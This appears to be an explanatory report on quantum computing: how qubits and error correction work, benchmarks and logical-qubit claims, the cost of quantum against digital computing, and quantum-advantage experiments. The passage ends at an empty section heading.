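# Quantum computing over the next decade: maturity, cost against digital computing, and effect on AI progress

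## How quantum computers work and what would make them competitive

A quantum computer stores information in quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, and computes by changing their joint quantum state. Physicists proposed such machines in the 1980s, partly as a way to simulate molecules and materials. Interest rose sharply after 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers in far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary computer. The difficulty of factoring protects a good deal of the world's encrypted traffic. (Most of the literature calls ordinary computers "classical". "Digital" is the plainer word, and it covers everything built from transistors, AI chips included.)

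A quantum computer can solve some problems in far fewer steps than a digital computer, but each step is slower, more expensive and more likely to fail. Quantum computers can compete over the next decade, in AI or elsewhere, only on problems where the reduction in steps is large enough to outweigh these disadvantages.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

A digital bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each of these values, and it is in superposition when both amplitudes are nonzero. Reading the qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, and the probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. The reading leaves the qubit in the state that came up and erases the earlier amplitudes.

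Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so two contributions to the same outcome can cancel. This is called interference. A gate is an operation that changes amplitudes without measuring the qubit. One common gate, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit in state 0 into an equal superposition, with amplitude 1/√2 for each outcome. It does the same to a qubit in state 1, except that the amplitude for 1 is negative. If the gate is applied twice to a qubit that starts at 0, two routes lead to the outcome 1, and their contributions of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel. The two routes to the outcome 0 contribute 1/2 each and add up to 1. Measuring the qubit after one gate would give 0 or 1 with equal probability, like tossing a fair coin. Measuring it after the second gate always gives 0, whereas a second coin toss would still be random.

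A register of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n zeros and ones, so the number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit and reaches about 10^15 at 50 qubits. Two-qubit gates, such as the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if the other is 1, can entangle the qubits, so that their joint state can't be described by describing each qubit separately.

A quantum computer can easily prepare a superposition of all possible answers, but reading it gives one answer at random, which is no better than guessing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, treats the common claim that a quantum computer tries all answers at once as the basic mistake in popular accounts, from which the others follow. A useful algorithm has to arrange its gates so that the contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to the right answer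 add up, even though the right answer isn't known in advance. Some problems have a structure that makes this possible, but for most, nobody knows how to do it or the gain is modest.

### Two sizes of speedup

Factoring has such a structure. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat with a period of four. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. The same method works, with small complications, for any number one might want to factor. But for a 600-digit number the period is extremely long, and no known digital method finds it quickly. Shor's algorithm puts a huge range of exponents into superposition, computes all their remainders, and then applies gates that cancel nearly all values except those that reveal the period. A digital computer can then calculate the period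 and the factors with simple arithmetic.

Factoring a longer number takes more work on any computer, but the work grows much more slowly with Shor's algorithm than with the best digital algorithm, the number field sieve. The digital record is 896 bits, or 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring a challenge number of that length in September 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or 30 years of work for one graphics chip, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Widely used encryption keys have 2,048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates from the sieve that a key of this length is about 35 billion times harder to factor, which would take about a trillion GPU-years. For Shor's algorithm, the number of steps grows as n² log n log log n for an n-bit number, according to *The Quantum Tortoise and the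 Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023), so going from 896 to 2,048 bits multiplies the steps by about six. People usually call this an exponential speedup, though strictly the sieve's work grows somewhat more slowly than an exponential.

Quantum computers offer a much smaller advantage in unstructured search. Suppose a lock has N combinations and nothing distinguishes the right one until someone tries it. A digital computer needs N/2 tries on average. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, starts with an amplitude of 1/√N on every combination. Each round reverses the sign of the right combination's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the right one by roughly 2/√N. After about 0.79√N rounds, a measurement will almost certainly give the right combination. For a million combinations, that means about 785 rounds instead of 500,000 tries.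 This speedup is quadratic, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better on a problem with no structure. Quantum steps are so slow that Eisert and Preskill (2025), in *Mind the gaps*, expect the speedup to matter only for very large instances, and probably not for many decades.

The evidence for the two speedups differs. The quadratic gap has been proved for truly unstructured search. For factoring, nobody has ruled out a fast digital method, and doing so would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. The case for Shor's advantage is that a great many people have looked for such a method without finding one. That is decent evidence for factoring, but it should not carry over automatically to newer quantum algorithms. Aaronson notes in the Quanta Magazine essay that conjectured quantum speedups have repeatedly disappeared once someone found a digital algorithm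 of similar performance.

### Errors and logical qubits

Quantum gates sometimes fail because stray fields, heat and imperfect control pulses disturb the qubits. Any interaction with the surroundings that records information about a qubit also acts like an unwanted measurement, an effect called decoherence. On good current hardware, a two-qubit gate fails about once in a thousand operations. At that rate, a program of 1,000 gates runs without an error 37% of the time, and a program of 10,000 gates does so about once in 22,000 attempts. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 700 million operations of one resource-intensive type of gate alone.

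Digital computers can correct errors by keeping spare copies of the data and comparing them. Quantum computers cannot do this, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction, which dates from 1995, instead spreads one qubit's information over several qubits and measures only relations between them. In the simplest scheme, three qubits store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree. If a disturbance has flipped the middle qubit, both checks fail, and this pattern shows which qubit flipped. Neither check reveals whether the stored value is 0 or 1, so a superposition of the two survives.

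The devices are called physical qubits, and the protected qubit they jointly encode is called a logical qubit. The three-qubit scheme handles bit flips, which swap 0 and 1. Qubits also undergo phase flips, which reverse the sign of an amplitude, so a full code needs a second set of checks. The surface code, the best-studied design, makes both sets of checks on a square grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. The machine repeats the checks throughout the computation, about once per microsecond on superconducting hardware, and a digital computer has to infer the likely errors as fast as the results arrive.

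The size of a code goes by its distance, d. A code of distance d corrects any (d−1)/2 errors, so it takes at least (d+1)/2 faults in an unlucky arrangement to corrupt the logical qubit. If each fault has a probability p, the chance of that many together shrinks as p to the power (d+1)/2. This is the idea behind the usual rule for the surface code:

p_L ≈ A(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p_L is the error rate of the logical qubit, p is that of the physical operations, A is a constant of about 0.1, and p_th is the threshold, about 0.01. A larger code also has more places where errors can occur, so enlarging it increases p_L when p is above p_th. When p is below p_th, each increase of d by two divides p_L by p_th/p, and builders can make errors as rare as they like by adding qubits, as long as the errors are not too strongly correlated.

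If p = 0.001, then p/p_th is one tenth. A logical error rate of 10^-12 would let a thousand logical qubits run for a hundred million steps with roughly a 10% chance of failure. To reach that rate, the rule requires 0.1 × 0.1^((d+1)/2) = 10^-12, so (d+1)/2 = 11 and d = 21. The grid has d² qubits to hold the data and nearly as many to make the checks, about 2d² in all, which is about 880 physical qubits per logical qubit when d = 21. Eisert and Preskill use a slightly looser target and get d ≈ 19. With an allowance for the space that logical gates take up, they estimate about a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, or a million for the whole machine.

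The number of physical qubits needed depends heavily on the hardware's error rate. If p rises to 0.005, still below the threshold, the same target requires d = 73 and more than 10,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. If p falls to 0.0001, it requires d = 11 and about 240. A machine that only just meets the threshold is therefore of little practical use, and cutting gate errors tenfold can help more than adding many qubits.

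The constants in this rule are rough. *Expressing and Analyzing Quantum Algorithms with Qualtran* (2024), which describes a software library for costing quantum programs, calls the common values "back of the envelope" and offers A = 0.03 as an alternative. With that value, d in the example above is still 21. Whether the rule holds at large distances matters more. Regev, Dilley and Bennink (2026), in *Closed form logical error rate approximations for surface codes*, reproduce it for the error rates and distances that researchers have studied, but find that it breaks down in some other regimes and that the benefit of ever larger codes tails off. Older sources often give higher overheads because they assume layouts that need more qubits. *Surface codes* (2012) used a layout with (2d−1)² qubits, nearly twice as many for the same distance, and put a logical qubit at 1,000 to 10,000 physical ones.

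Other codes store more logical qubits in the same number of data qubits. One quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) code stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12, where the surface code would store one. But the checks must link qubits that are far apart, which is difficult on a chip.

Error correction is easily confused with post-selection, a simpler method used in many experiments, which only detects errors and discards the runs in which they occur. Post-selection works well for short programs but badly for long ones, because too few runs survive. If each stage of a program has a 10% chance of a detected error, 35% of runs survive ten stages, and about one in 38,000 survives a hundred. To run long programs, a machine must be fault-tolerant, which means that it computes on logical qubits and corrects them as it goes, without letting single faults spread into errors that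 the code cannot repair.

### The expensive gates

Some logical gates take more qubits and time than others. In codes such as the surface code, the Clifford gates, which include the CNOT and Hadamard gates, take relatively little of either. But a digital computer can efficiently simulate any program that consists only of Clifford gates, so a quantum program worth running also needs other gates. The usual additions are the T gate, which turns the phase of one amplitude by 45 degrees, and the Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. The Toffoli gate is the quantum counterpart of the digital AND, so programs full of arithmetic, such as factoring, need many of them.

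To carry out these gates reliably, a machine prepares auxiliary states, known as magic states, in a separate area called a factory, where it also checks or purifies them. Each gate uses up one or more of these states. Producing them takes so much more space and time than the rest of the computation that researchers generally measure the length of a fault-tolerant program by its T or Toffoli gates alone. An exact Toffoli gate takes seven T gates, as Proctor and colleagues explain, but many Toffoli gates only compute a temporary result that the program later erases, and those need only four. Rotations by an arbitrary angle, common in simulations of materials, can take dozens of T or Toffoli gates each.

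*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes error-correction cycles of one microsecond and a factory that needs 21 cycles to make each magic state. In those 21 microseconds, a digital processor core running at 5 gigahertz goes through about 100,000 clock cycles, and a data centre has many cores.

### Kinds of hardware

Several competing technologies can supply the physical qubits. Superconducting circuits are chips that work at about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in electric fields, and neutral-atom machines hold uncharged ones in focused laser beams. Photonic machines encode qubits in light. Cat qubits are a type of superconducting qubit in which two oscillations of opposite phase in a microwave circuit represent 0 and 1.

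The table's figures for the first four types are representative values from Kaneko (2026), in *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization*, except for the switching time and connectivity of photons, which come from *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026). The cat-qubit figures are less certain because the gate time comes from simulations in *Bias-preserving cat-cat CNOT gate via vacuum-conditional beam-splitter* (2026) and the error rate is an assumption that Pappalardo and colleagues make about future devices.

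| Hardware | Time for a two-qubit gate | Error per two-qubit gate | Which qubits can interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | Tens to hundreds of nanoseconds | About 0.1% at best | Fixed neighbours on the chip |
| Trapped ions | About 10 to 200 microseconds | About 0.1% at best | Any pair, by moving ions |
| Neutral atoms | Under one to a few microseconds | About 0.5% to 1% | Flexible, by moving atoms |
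| Photons | No fixed gate time; switching under a microsecond | About 0.8%, excluding lost photons | Almost any pair, through optical switches |
| Cat qubits | About 50 nanoseconds (simulation) | 0.05% phase flips (assumption); bit flips very rare | Fixed neighbours on the chip |

The speed gap between chips and atoms is larger than gate times alone suggest, because moving atoms and reading them out is also slow. When Proctor and colleagues ran the same family of test programs on several machines, Google's superconducting chip Willow performed operations about 66,000 times faster than Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine Helios-1, but Helios-1 could run programs seven times larger. This is partly because distant qubits on a chip can interact only after a series of extra gates has brought their states together, and each of those gates can fail. Fast machines whose qubits interact only with fixed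 neighbours may therefore suit different codes and problems from slow machines whose qubits can interact more freely. Kaneko thinks it plausible that several types will coexist for the foreseeable future.

Cat qubits are meant to simplify the error-correcting code by making the physical qubit more complicated. Putting more photons in the circuit suppresses bit flips exponentially, while phase flips rise only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips become rare enough to ignore, a line of d qubits can replace a d-by-d grid, as *Brace for impact* (2025) describes. However, Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that factoring a 2,048-bit number this way needs a qubit that goes about a hundred years without a bit flip, or about an hour if a further layer of code protects it. Even a much smaller test problem would need two months without a bit flip, far longer than experimenters have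 measured.

### Feasible, faster, cheaper

To be competitive, a quantum computer must be able to run a program and also be worth using for the job. No existing machine comes near to running Shor's algorithm on a 2,048-bit number, but any machine that could would almost certainly beat every digital computer at it. For search, the problem is speed. Choi and colleagues point out that about 40 logical qubits are enough to number the entries of a list a trillion long, so a fairly small fault-tolerant machine could hold the problem. But they estimate that a digital computer does a million operations in the time of one quantum operation. On that estimate, the quantum search only matches a digital one when the list reaches a trillion entries, even if the data are already in a form the algorithm can use.

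A quantum computer has quantum advantage on a problem if it solves the problem faster than any digital computer. It has quantum economic advantage, a term Choi and colleagues coined, if it solves the problem faster than a digital computer of comparable cost. This weaker standard is usually the relevant one for a buyer, who lacks access to the world's largest supercomputer.

Suppose a $50 million quantum computer finishes a job in 10 hours and a $50 million digital cluster takes 40. The quantum computer has an economic advantage because it is faster for the same price. But it has no quantum advantage if a $600 million supercomputer, with twelve times the cluster's capacity, can do the job in a little over three hours. The quantum computer is still the sensible purchase for anyone with $50 million to spend.

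Taken literally, the definitions mean that any machine with a quantum advantage also has a quantum economic advantage, since a machine that outruns every digital computer also outruns those of its own price. But it may still cost more per answer. Consider a job whose steps must follow one another, so that extra processors don't help. The $50 million quantum computer takes 10 hours, and every digital computer, from a $1 million server upwards, takes 20. If both machines last equally long and their running costs are in proportion to their prices, the quantum computer's answer costs 25 times as much as the server's. Only a customer who cannot wait another ten hours has a reason to pay that, so the advantage is not economic in the everyday sense. Anyone comparing the machines in money therefore has to state whether they are fixing the budget, in which case the faster machine wins, or the job,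 in which case the one with the lower cost per answer does.

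## What today's machines can run

Companies usually describe a quantum computer by its number of qubits and the error rate of its gates. But how large a program the machine can finish also depends on which qubits can interact and on the errors that build up while qubits wait or move. Proctor and colleagues therefore measured program size directly, on machines from Google, IBM and Quantinuum. The best-studied useful problems need programs more than a hundred thousand times larger than the largest that passed their test.

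### A benchmark for program size

The QUOPS (quantum universal operation performance system) benchmark consists of random programs that alternate between rotating every qubit by a random angle and applying CNOT gates to pairs of qubits. A program's width is the number of qubits it uses, and its size is the number of rotations plus twice the number of CNOT gates. Simulations of magnets and other materials have much the same structure, so a machine that can run random programs of a given width and size can probably run simulations of similar width and size.

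Nobody can check the output of a large random program, because digital computers cannot calculate the right answer in a reasonable time. The experimenters instead ran mirror programs, which apply a series of gates and then undo them in reverse order. A perfect machine would end up where it started, so departures from the starting state show how well the real machine handled the original program. The score, called polarization, is 1 for perfect execution and 0 for pure noise. A machine passes at a given width and size if the average polarization is at least 1/√e, or about 61%, with 95% confidence. Roughly speaking, a program at this limit has half an error per run on average, which leaves a 61% chance of no error.

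A machine's score is the size of the largest program it passes, counting only programs whose size is between the square and the cube of their width. This excludes very narrow or very short programs, which digital computers can easily simulate.

| Machine | Qubits available | Width of best program | QUOPS score | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (Google) | 105 | 6 | 216 | 20 million |
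| ibm_boston (IBM) | 156 | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| H2-1 (Quantinuum) | 56 | 12 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Helios-1 (Quantinuum) | 98 | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios-1 with logical qubits | 98 | 4 | 40 | 4.9 |

The speeds take into account the extra runs needed to make up for errors. Helios-1's score corresponds to 47 rounds of rotations and CNOT gates on 16 qubits, and Willow's to 18 rounds on six. All the machines did best with a small fraction of their qubits, because each added qubit brings more gates that can fail. Willow's 216 is the most the rule allows with six qubits, so a higher score would have required a program that used more qubits, and the overhead of connecting distant qubits on a chip grows with the number used.

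The comparison may favour the ion machines somewhat. Many of the co-authors work at Quantinuum, and the random programs use gates between distant qubits, which are easy when ions can move. A simulation of particles that interact only with their neighbours on a flat grid would suit the chips better. But even a tenfold correction in the chips' favour would leave them about as far from running useful programs as Helios-1 is now.

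Users can also run larger programs on the same machine by accepting noisier output and averaging over many more runs, a technique called error mitigation. Lowering the required polarization to 1% multiplies the number of runs by about 10,000. At that threshold, Proctor and colleagues estimate a maximum program size of 20,442 for Helios-1, partly by extrapolation and at a speed of 0.29 operations per second, and 651 for Willow. Mitigation increases the maximum program size by a factor of three to fourteen but reduces speed by three or more orders of magnitude.

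### The gap to useful programs

The two target problems are factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key and calculating an energy level of FeMoco, the iron-molybdenum core of an enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. FeMoco has become a standard test molecule for quantum chemistry. Proctor and colleagues converted the gate counts of the most efficient published programs for both problems into QUOPS sizes, getting 2.5 × 10^8 for the key and 3.4 × 10^8 for FeMoco. Helios-1 falls short by factors of about 170,000 and 230,000, respectively.

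Raw speed is a smaller obstacle. Finishing within five days would require 5,700 operations per second for the key and 800 for FeMoco. Willow is already about 3,500 times faster than the higher rate, and Helios-1 is within a factor of 20 of it. But these speeds are for unencoded qubits, and error correction will use up much of the margin.

The same paper estimates scores for earlier machines, going back to 2018. Scores have doubled about every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, Helios-1 would reach the RSA target in 24 years, after a little over 17 more doublings, and IBM's machine would reach it in 42 years, after about 20. The paper's range of 2050 to 2070 comes from these two estimates.

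That range comes from a trend in unencoded machines, so it is not a forecast of when useful quantum computers will arrive. These machines' scores can grow only in proportion to the fall in their error rates. Helios-1's two-qubit gates fail about once in 1,250 operations. To run the RSA program without encoding, they would have to fail 170,000 times less often, or about once in 200 million. Proctor and colleagues expect the trend to flatten long before that, and would find a score much above 10,000 on unencoded qubits "remarkable and surprising". The trend will therefore probably never reach the target. A machine with error correction is not bound by the trend, since its builders can also reduce errors by adding qubits.

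### Why encoding still lowers the score

The last row of the table seems to show the opposite. When Proctor and colleagues ran the benchmark on logical qubits, Helios-1's score fell from 1,504 to 40 and its speed from 303 operations per second to about five.

The experiment used the Steane code, which stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones at distance 3. The machine held up to eight logical qubits. The benchmark's random rotations are much harder to run on encoded qubits. A rotation is one of the easiest operations on bare ions, but the Steane code has no direct way to perform one, so the programmers had to approximate each rotation with resource-intensive T gates. One accurate rotation can take dozens of T gates, but all the rotations in a program of size 40 together used at most 20, and ten on average, so part of the error came from crude approximation.

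Each round of error correction also adds gates, which can fail too. At distance 3 on present hardware, the code removes too few errors to make up for this overhead. Larger codes remove far more errors, but a 98-qubit machine could not hold enough logical qubits if it used them.

The team chose the Steane code for its simplicity, and the same ions can do better. Better magic states and other changes to the procedure raised the score from 24 in the first version to 40 on the same hardware. Redesigning the error correction, also on that hardware, increased the speed from 1.3 to 4.9 operations per second.

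The researchers also calculated what larger machines of similar quality could do. On a grid of qubits with a gate error of one in a thousand, unencoded programs would score at most about 330, however many qubits the machine had. With the surface code, 5,000 to 50,000 such qubits would score between 2,000 and 270,000. A fully connected machine with 10,000 qubits and a tenth of the two-qubit error rate could reach 2.2 million. That is about a hundredth of the score needed to factor the key, but far higher than any machine could reach without encoding. The researchers suggest that 20 to 30 logical qubits, encoded in 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, would beat every unencoded machine, and they regard that as the next major milestone.

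### Do larger codes make fewer errors?

All these projections assume that the logical error rate keeps falling as the code grows, which happens only if the physical error rate is below the threshold. Google showed this drop in logical errors for the surface code on Willow, in a result published in *Nature* in 2025, and Proctor and colleagues now count it among the field's established foundations.

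Groups working with neutral atoms have since also reported that errors fall as the code grows. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review, reports that errors in a surface code fell by a factor of 2.14 when the code grew to distance 5. A second review with the same main title, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), reports that the company Atom Computing ran many rounds of correction with a toric code and saw fewer errors in larger versions of the code.

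That factor is the ratio p_th/p from the rule given earlier. With a factor of 2.14, a machine must increase its distance by about six to cut its errors tenfold, while with a factor of 12 an increase of two is enough.

The lowest error rates so far come from Quantinuum's Helios. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) tested C4-Helix, a code that stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits at distance 6. They put the logical qubits in a known state, ran 20 rounds of error correction, and read them out. The error rate was 4.6 × 10^-5 per logical qubit per round, against 2.1 × 10^-4 for a smaller code of distance 3. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 × 10^-5 to 1.1 × 10^-4. They tested only one type of starting state, though it was the type most exposed to phase flips,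 the main storage error on this machine.

Storage is the easiest task for a logical qubit, so the team also ran long random sequences of Clifford gates on the encoded pair. The error was 2.8 × 10^-4 per two-qubit operation, about four times lower than without encoding. They then entangled the pair with a logical qubit in a surface code. A complete computer could use such a link to bring in magic states from a code better suited to making them, but the experiment did not transfer any.

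In October 2026 a Quantinuum team with largely the same members improved the storage figure about tenfold (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*). They used the colour code, which needs fewer physical qubits than the surface code at the same distance and allows simple Clifford gates. Each run again had 20 rounds of correction.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Error per round |
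|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 0.0005% |

*'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported the last figure, a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, in late November. Quantinuum's press release, reprinted by Thailand Business News as *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, described it as "just five errors in a million operations". "Operations" is misleading, because the 0.0005% is the chance that one idle logical qubit picks up an error in one round of checks. For logical gates, the best result in the paper is 0.007% per two-qubit Clifford operation, about 14 times higher. That result comes from the distance-5 code because two blocks of distance 7 do not fit on the machine.

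The record is also based on three failures. The 68% confidence interval is wide, from 0.0003% to 0.0009%, but this does not change the conclusion. Over all three distances, the error fell by a factor of about 12 per step. It fell by a factor of 14 from distance 3 to 5 and about 8 from 5 to 7, but there were too few failures to tell whether the benefit is shrinking.

Much of the gain came from correcting leakage, which happens when an ion ends up in an energy level that represents neither 0 nor 1. Gates on a leaked ion then spread errors to other ions. The team used laser pulses to return leaked ions to the two proper levels while other ions were being moved and cooled, so the correction took no extra time. It lowered the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

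If the factor of 12 held at larger sizes, five more steps would bring the error per round below 10^-10. The code would then have distance 17 and need 433 physical qubits per logical qubit. At a factor of 2.14, it would take 15 steps from the same starting error rate, which is why the Helios result matters for the cost of future machines. At the present error rate, a machine with 1,400 logical qubits, about the number in the RSA program, would suffer an error roughly every 140 rounds.

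This experiment still lacks two parts of a working computer. The researchers worked out the corrections after the runs had ended, but a program with T gates needs them during the run because later steps depend on them. This looks solvable, since their neural-network decoders took between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds per round in tests, about ten times faster than the machine produces the data. The harder part is preparing magic states in the colour code with errors that also fall as the code grows, which Lavasani and colleagues name as the remaining component. The decoder timings also imply that a round on Helios takes several milliseconds. Superconducting chips need about a microsecond per round, so they could use a larger code, run many more rounds and still finish sooner.

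### Counting logical qubits

Press releases often lead with the number of logical qubits, which is almost meaningless on its own. The experiments on Helios are a good example because they all used the same type of machine, with 98 physical qubits.

| Code | Distance | Logical qubits | Response to a detected error | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg | 2 | 94 | Discard the run | Preparing one large entangled state |
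| Two-level iceberg | 4 | 48 | Correct it if possible, otherwise discard the run | Storage for one round, entangled states |
| Steane | 3 | Up to 8 | Correct it | Short programs with T gates |
| C4-Helix | 6 | 2 per block | Correct it | Storage, Clifford gates |
| Colour code | 7 | 1 | Correct it | Storage |

The two iceberg codes come from Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*. An iceberg code encodes any even number of logical qubits and needs only two more physical qubits than logical ones. The two extra qubits allow two checks on the whole block, one for bit flips and one for phase flips. A failed check shows that an error occurred but not where, so the machine cannot correct it and the user has to discard the run.

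Error detection can still be useful. A simulation of a small three-dimensional magnet, using 64 logical qubits in an iceberg code, had an effective error per gate about 30% lower than without encoding. But the method relies on post-selection, which discards runs where an error is detected, and each added gate increases the share of runs discarded. A count of 94 logical qubits therefore doesn't show whether the machine could run a long program.

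The two-level version can correct single faults, but it halves the number of logical qubits. Only 62% of runs survived one round of checks, because the code still detects many pairs of faults that it cannot correct, and those runs are discarded. At that rate, fewer than 1% of runs would survive ten rounds. Dasu and colleagues argue that such discarding should not count as unscalable, since the share of lost runs also falls as the distance grows. They have some evidence from a smaller test with four logical qubits, in which 94.5% of runs survived each round at distance 2 and 97.2% at distance 4. At those rates, 0.3% and 6% of runs, respectively, would survive a hundred rounds. The argument is fair for a series of ever larger codes, but it does not apply to the counts of 94 or 48 logical qubits, which are only possible because the distance is small.

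Other companies' logical-qubit counts need the same care. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the neutral-atom company Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms with a distance-2 code. The largest neutral-atom experiment in *Neutral atom quantum computing* had 96 logical qubits with a distance-4 code. A ranking by count would put the colour-code qubit with the record-low error rate last, because it is only one logical qubit.

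Improvement factors can mislead in a similar way. *Microsoft's application of error correction to trapped-ion qubits published in Nature*, by Microsoft executive Troyer, reports error rates 11 to 800 times lower than those of unencoded circuits on Quantinuum hardware, with up to 12 logical qubits. The factor of 800 is for preparing a single entangled pair, where the error fell from about 0.8% to 0.001%. For repeated error correction, which is closer to what a long program needs, the factor was 51. The experiments combined error correction with error detection, and the account doesn't report the share of runs discarded.

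Troyer also helped write a stricter standard for what counts as a logical qubit. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) argues that the term now covers such a wide range of demonstrations that they cannot be compared. Troyer and Nayak work at Microsoft and Martinis at Qolab, both of which are competing to build quantum computers, but the paper's four conditions do not obviously favour one type of machine. Repeated error correction must preserve the qubit throughout the computation. The machine must be able to perform every kind of logical gate on it fault-tolerantly, with decoding fast enough for later steps to depend on earlier measurements. The code must belong to a family in which adding physical qubits predictably lowers the error rate. Finally, there must be a credible way to build hundreds or thousands of such qubits without making them worse.

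No experiment in the table meets all four conditions. The 94-qubit iceberg code fails the first. The colour code meets the first in storage and gives the best evidence yet for the third, but it has no T gates, and a single logical qubit takes up most of the machine. The Steane-code processor ran programs with T gates under error correction, but only at distance 3 and with a higher error rate than bare ions. Troyer and colleagues expect the least demanding useful applications to need more than a hundred logical qubits with error rates around 10^-10, and large problems in chemistry and codebreaking to need more than a thousand with error rates of 10^-15 or lower.

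## Contests between quantum processors and supercomputers

Today's quantum computers fall far short of running useful programs, but several can produce output that is extremely hard to obtain in any other way. In a quantum advantage experiment, researchers pick a task that suits their processor, whether or not it is useful, then run it and estimate how long a supercomputer would need to match the result. Several of these estimates proved far too high once other researchers looked for a better digital method, while others have held up so far.

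### Random circuits and the checking problem

The most common task is random-circuit sampling. The experimenters choose gates at random, run the resulting circuit many times and record the string of zeros and ones from each run. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the correct probabilities. For large, deep circuits with few errors, the work required by known digital methods grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

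This also makes the output hard to check. The standard test, cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB), requires a digital computer to calculate the ideal probability p(x) of each string x that the processor produced. For n qubits, the score is

XEB = 2^n × (average of p(x)) − 1

A perfect sampler scores about 1, and a source of uniformly random strings scores about 0. But if a digital computer can calculate the p(x) needed for the score, the circuit is probably too easy to support a claim of advantage. Experimenters therefore measure the score on smaller or simplified circuits and use it to infer how well the processor ran the hard circuit.

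The first claim of quantum advantage came in 2019, when Google's 53-qubit superconducting processor took 200 seconds for a task that the experimenters estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) note that this estimate was for one particular algorithm and was not a lower limit. Another group soon estimated two and a half days on a supercomputer. Later groups cut the time to days on a small cluster of GPUs, then hours, then minutes, and eventually produced better samples in less time than the quantum processor had taken.

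These exchanges have since become much faster. In late 2025, IBM and other organisations launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where researchers post circuits and results and others try to match them with digital computers. An early entry from the company BlueQubit used peaked circuits, in which one output string is far more likely than the rest. The designer knows which string it is, so anyone can check the answer. According to IBM's blog post *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a Quantinuum machine found the string in about two hours in October 2025, and BlueQubit extrapolated that its own digital method would need 3.2 million years. By February 2026, new digital methods could solve BlueQubit's circuits in anywhere from seconds to an hour.

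### IBM's circuit with built-in checks

On 30 July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced in a press release that a 70-qubit circuit with 468 T gates met the criteria for quantum advantage. The run took about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, director of IBM Research, said the field was now "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* to solve the checking problem. They start with a random circuit made only of Clifford gates, which a digital computer can simulate efficiently. The circuit prepares a graph state, a highly entangled state that can be described completely by drawing the qubits as points and joining certain pairs with lines. Theory predicts the results of many joint measurements on such a state with certainty. They estimate the fidelity, which is 1 if the state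 is perfect and close to 0 if it is mostly noise, by making a random selection of these measurements.

Extra qubits run checks during the circuit, and the team keeps only the runs in which no check reports an error. Finally, the team inserts T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, only at points where they don't affect the checks. On IBM's hardware, a T gate is just a change in the timing reference for later pulses, so it adds almost no noise. The hard circuit should therefore have the same errors as the easy one and pass the checks equally often, so the fidelity measured on the easy circuit also applies to the hard one, after a small deduction.

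The revised version of the paper reports a circuit with 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates. Only 0.038% of runs passed the checks, which left 1,389 samples from roughly 3.6 million runs in 14.5 minutes. An easier version of the circuit, without T gates, had a fidelity of 0.38. The team calculated that adding the T gates could lower this by about 0.01. After allowing for statistical error, it estimated with 95% confidence that the fidelity of the circuit with T gates was at least 0.349. Discarding runs that failed the checks raised the easier circuit's fidelity 131-fold and cut the rate of usable samples 990-fold.

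The press release called the 70 qubits "logical" and the method error correction. In the terms used here, the method is error detection with post-selection. Martiel and colleagues write that the overhead of discarding runs prevents it from scaling indefinitely. Their certificate also assumes that the T gates are free of noise. The team tested this assumption on circuits with few enough T gates to check by other means, and the bound held.

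### The digital replies

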